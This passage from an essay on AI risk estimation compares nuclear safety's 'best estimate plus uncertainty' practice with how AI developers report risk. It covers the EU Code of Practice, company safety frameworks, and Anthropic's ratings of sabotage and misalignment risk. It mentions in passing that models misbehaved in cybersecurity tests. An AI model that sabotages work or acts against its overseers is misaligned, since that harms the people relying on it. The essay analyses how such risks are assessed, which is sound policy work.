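Reactor engineers have made a related change in how they calculate the effects of accidents. American regulations let them use either a deliberately conservative computer model or a realistic one with a quantitative analysis of its uncertainty, called "best estimate plus uncertainty". With the second method, an engineer estimates a range for, say, the peak temperature of the fuel rods and compares the upper end with the legal limit, so the engineer adds caution once, where a regulator can see how large it is.

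According to *Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty-Informed Deterministic Safety Evaluation*, the industry has moved towards such methods over two decades, and operators have gained flexibility and, in some cases, power output. Those gains warrant some suspicion, because an operator who runs a reactor harder uses up margin that the old assumptions provided. The advantage is less obvious for new reactors. Their safety features practically eliminate fuel damage in the accidents they are designed for, so they may pass even under the worst assumptions and not need a realistic estimate.

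The same reasoning would work for AI. If a developer's upper bound on a risk is 0.01% and the threshold is 0.1%, the bound is enough to show that the risk is below the threshold. If the bound is 1%, the developer also needs the mean, which could be on either side of the threshold. The mean is harder for AI analysts to estimate than for reactor engineers, because AI analysts have no well-tested physical model and must get much of the range from expert judgement. Nichols and Zeckhauser conceded the same about cancer, and suggested collecting subjective probabilities from several experts until the biology was better understood.

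### Allowing for what the model leaves out

The worry about unknown failures is the best argument for high figures, but an analyst can meet it without exaggerating. Suppose a risk model gives 0.01%, and the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that it omits something important, in which case the risk would be about 2%. The analyst's actual belief is

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.11%.

This estimate is 11 times the model's output, and it is the honest one to report. An analyst who reports 0.01% because the model produced that figure is understating their own belief.

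More doubt about a model usually raises the mean further. The mean of a lognormal belief is 2.7 times its median if the 95th percentile is ten times the median, and 8.5 times its median if the 95th percentile is 30 times the median.

The mean is also higher when steps depend on a common cause. Suppose each of three steps has a probability of either 1% or 19%, with equal chances, so that each averages 10%. If the steps are independent, the average product is 0.1%. But a more capable AI model might make all three more likely. If the probabilities are always all high or all low, the average product is 0.34%, and an analyst who multiplies the three averages will report less than a third of the real risk.

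The drawback is that the final number may depend almost entirely on a guess. If the analyst puts the chance of a serious omission at 0.5% instead of 5%, the honest report falls from 0.11% to 0.02%. The analyst should therefore show the model's output and the allowance for omissions separately, rather than hide a multiplier inside each step, so that readers can dispute the allowance without discarding the output.

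### Complacent readers and lowballing developers

People may not ignore small probabilities. Reason's *Fear Factor* (2011) reports experiments by Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser in which students were willing to pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional story about cancer. The students only stated what they would pay, and officials may respond differently. But the result suggests that people's reactions depend heavily on how the harm is described. If so, raising the probability estimate is a clumsy way to get attention.

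Putting caution into the probability may also stop working. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected that policy makers who learned the figures were inflated would discount them and fall back on considerations such as affordability and short-term political pressure. The evidence on false alarms does not settle how strongly people react to repeated exaggeration. If they do react, they will discount honest forecasters' figures too.

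Exaggerating a risk because a developer is understating it has a similar weakness. Suppose a developer and a critic both believe the risk is 1%, but the developer reports 0.1% and the critic reports 10%. A reader who averages the two gets about 5%. A reader who takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale gets 1%, but only because both reports are off by the same factor. Either way, the public sees estimates that differ a hundredfold, even though the developer and the critic believe the same number. A regulator who suspects a developer of understating the risk can instead demand better evidence or set a stricter bar for approval.

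A society can still be more cautious than the expected loss alone would justify. If a $100,000 house has a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down, the expected loss is $100, but many people would pay $200 to insure it without believing that fires are twice as common as they are. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, but they were writing mainly about scattered cases of cancer. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than the sum of the deaths involved can reasonably disagree and put a higher value on the loss, which lowers the threshold for acting.

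### Upper bounds with a label

An upper bound is honest if its author labels it as one. "I am 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000" and "my estimate of the rate is one in 50,000" can both accurately describe the same belief. The Safety Case Forum therefore asks authors to identify their cautious assumptions. It also notes that even "best estimate" is ambiguous, since it might refer to a mean, a median or the most likely value.

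Where evaluators can later measure the true frequency q, they can score such bounds with the unequal penalties that Christoffersen and Diebold studied. If a forecaster loses 19 points for each unit by which q exceeds the reported bound r, and one point for each unit by which q falls short of it, the best report is the value that q has a 95% chance of falling below. Over many forecasts, about one true frequency in 20 should exceed its bound. An evaluator can openly punish underestimates much more heavily than overestimates in this way, because the forecaster and the reader both know that the number is a bound.

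A catastrophe that happens once or never has no measured rate to compare with an upper bound on its probability. People also shouldn't use the bound as though it were p. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare a chemical that definitely causes one cancer per 10,000 people each year with one that is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of causing one per 1,000. The second chemical's upper bound is ten times as high, but its expected risk is one in 20,000, half that of the first.

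### What AI developers report

Europe's main guidance on reporting AI risks is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), a voluntary code meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic" risk. They can give the estimate as a probability distribution, a range of percentages paired with a range of damages, or a single word such as "moderate".

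The Code requires caution in the decision. Developers set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them with a safety margin, which has to allow for weak tests, safeguards that might fail and improvements in the model after the assessment. They must explain the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office. This is close to the nuclear approach, except that the Code doesn't require the estimate to be a mean. A developer could add the margin to an estimate that is already cautious, or use it to offset an optimistic one. If the estimate is only a word such as "moderate", the AI Office would struggle to tell which the developer had done.

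Developers' own policies contain even fewer probabilities. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. No company defined the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, and none published probability scores for its risk models. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't make clear what chance of such harm it would accept. Most thresholds concerned a model's abilities and used undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Without an acceptable probability, a framework has no threshold in the cost-loss sense, so outsiders can't check whether the company has set one cautiously.

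Anthropic's policy comes closer to requiring numbers. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with regular Risk Reports that "quantify risk" across its deployed models. But Anthropic has still stated its overall conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic called the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model very low but higher than for earlier models. Because the label stayed the same, a reader who followed only the labels would have missed the increase.

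In August 2026, Anthropic changed its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. By his account, the company's claims supported "very low", but it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. In a later document on two newer models, Anthropic also attributed the rating to "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

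Greater uncertainty may have raised the company's mean estimate of the risk, in which case "low" is what it believes. Or the company may still believe the risk is "very low" and have added a margin for caution, in which case a regulator who adds another margin will count the caution twice. Mowshowitz thought the uncertainty alone justified the higher rating. The company could have shown which it did by publishing separate numbers for its estimate and its margin.

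### Nobody keeps score

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic aims to have credible independent experts review these reports. Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern the company has been able to request such a review, though Mowshowitz notes that it didn't request one for the August report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on non-public material from the company, found the February report's case for "very low" inadequate. Reviewers like METR judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but neither the EU Code nor Anthropic's description of its policy provides for anyone to score the estimates later against what happened.

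A developer therefore has more reason to understate its estimates than to overstate them. Without scoring, no penalty limits how far it lowers them, so even a small benefit from deployment is a reason to report the lowest rating that reviewers and the public will accept. Legal penalties don't correct this. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but the fine is for breaking a commitment, not for a bad estimate, and if anything it encourages developers to commit to little.

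Other motives clearly have some influence, since Anthropic chose to raise its rating when it could have left it unchanged. But raising it may have done the company little harm. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Nobody can prove a rating of "low" wrong, even after a disaster, because improbable events sometimes happen.

Under the EU Code, the safety margin should take account of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", but nobody can calculate that accuracy if the assessments describe risk only in words. Another of the Code's requirements could produce a usable record. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may give a probability distribution over dates. The AI Office receives these estimates unredacted and could score many of them within a few years. However,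 developers would have some control over the results, because they decide when to train the model and where each tier begins.
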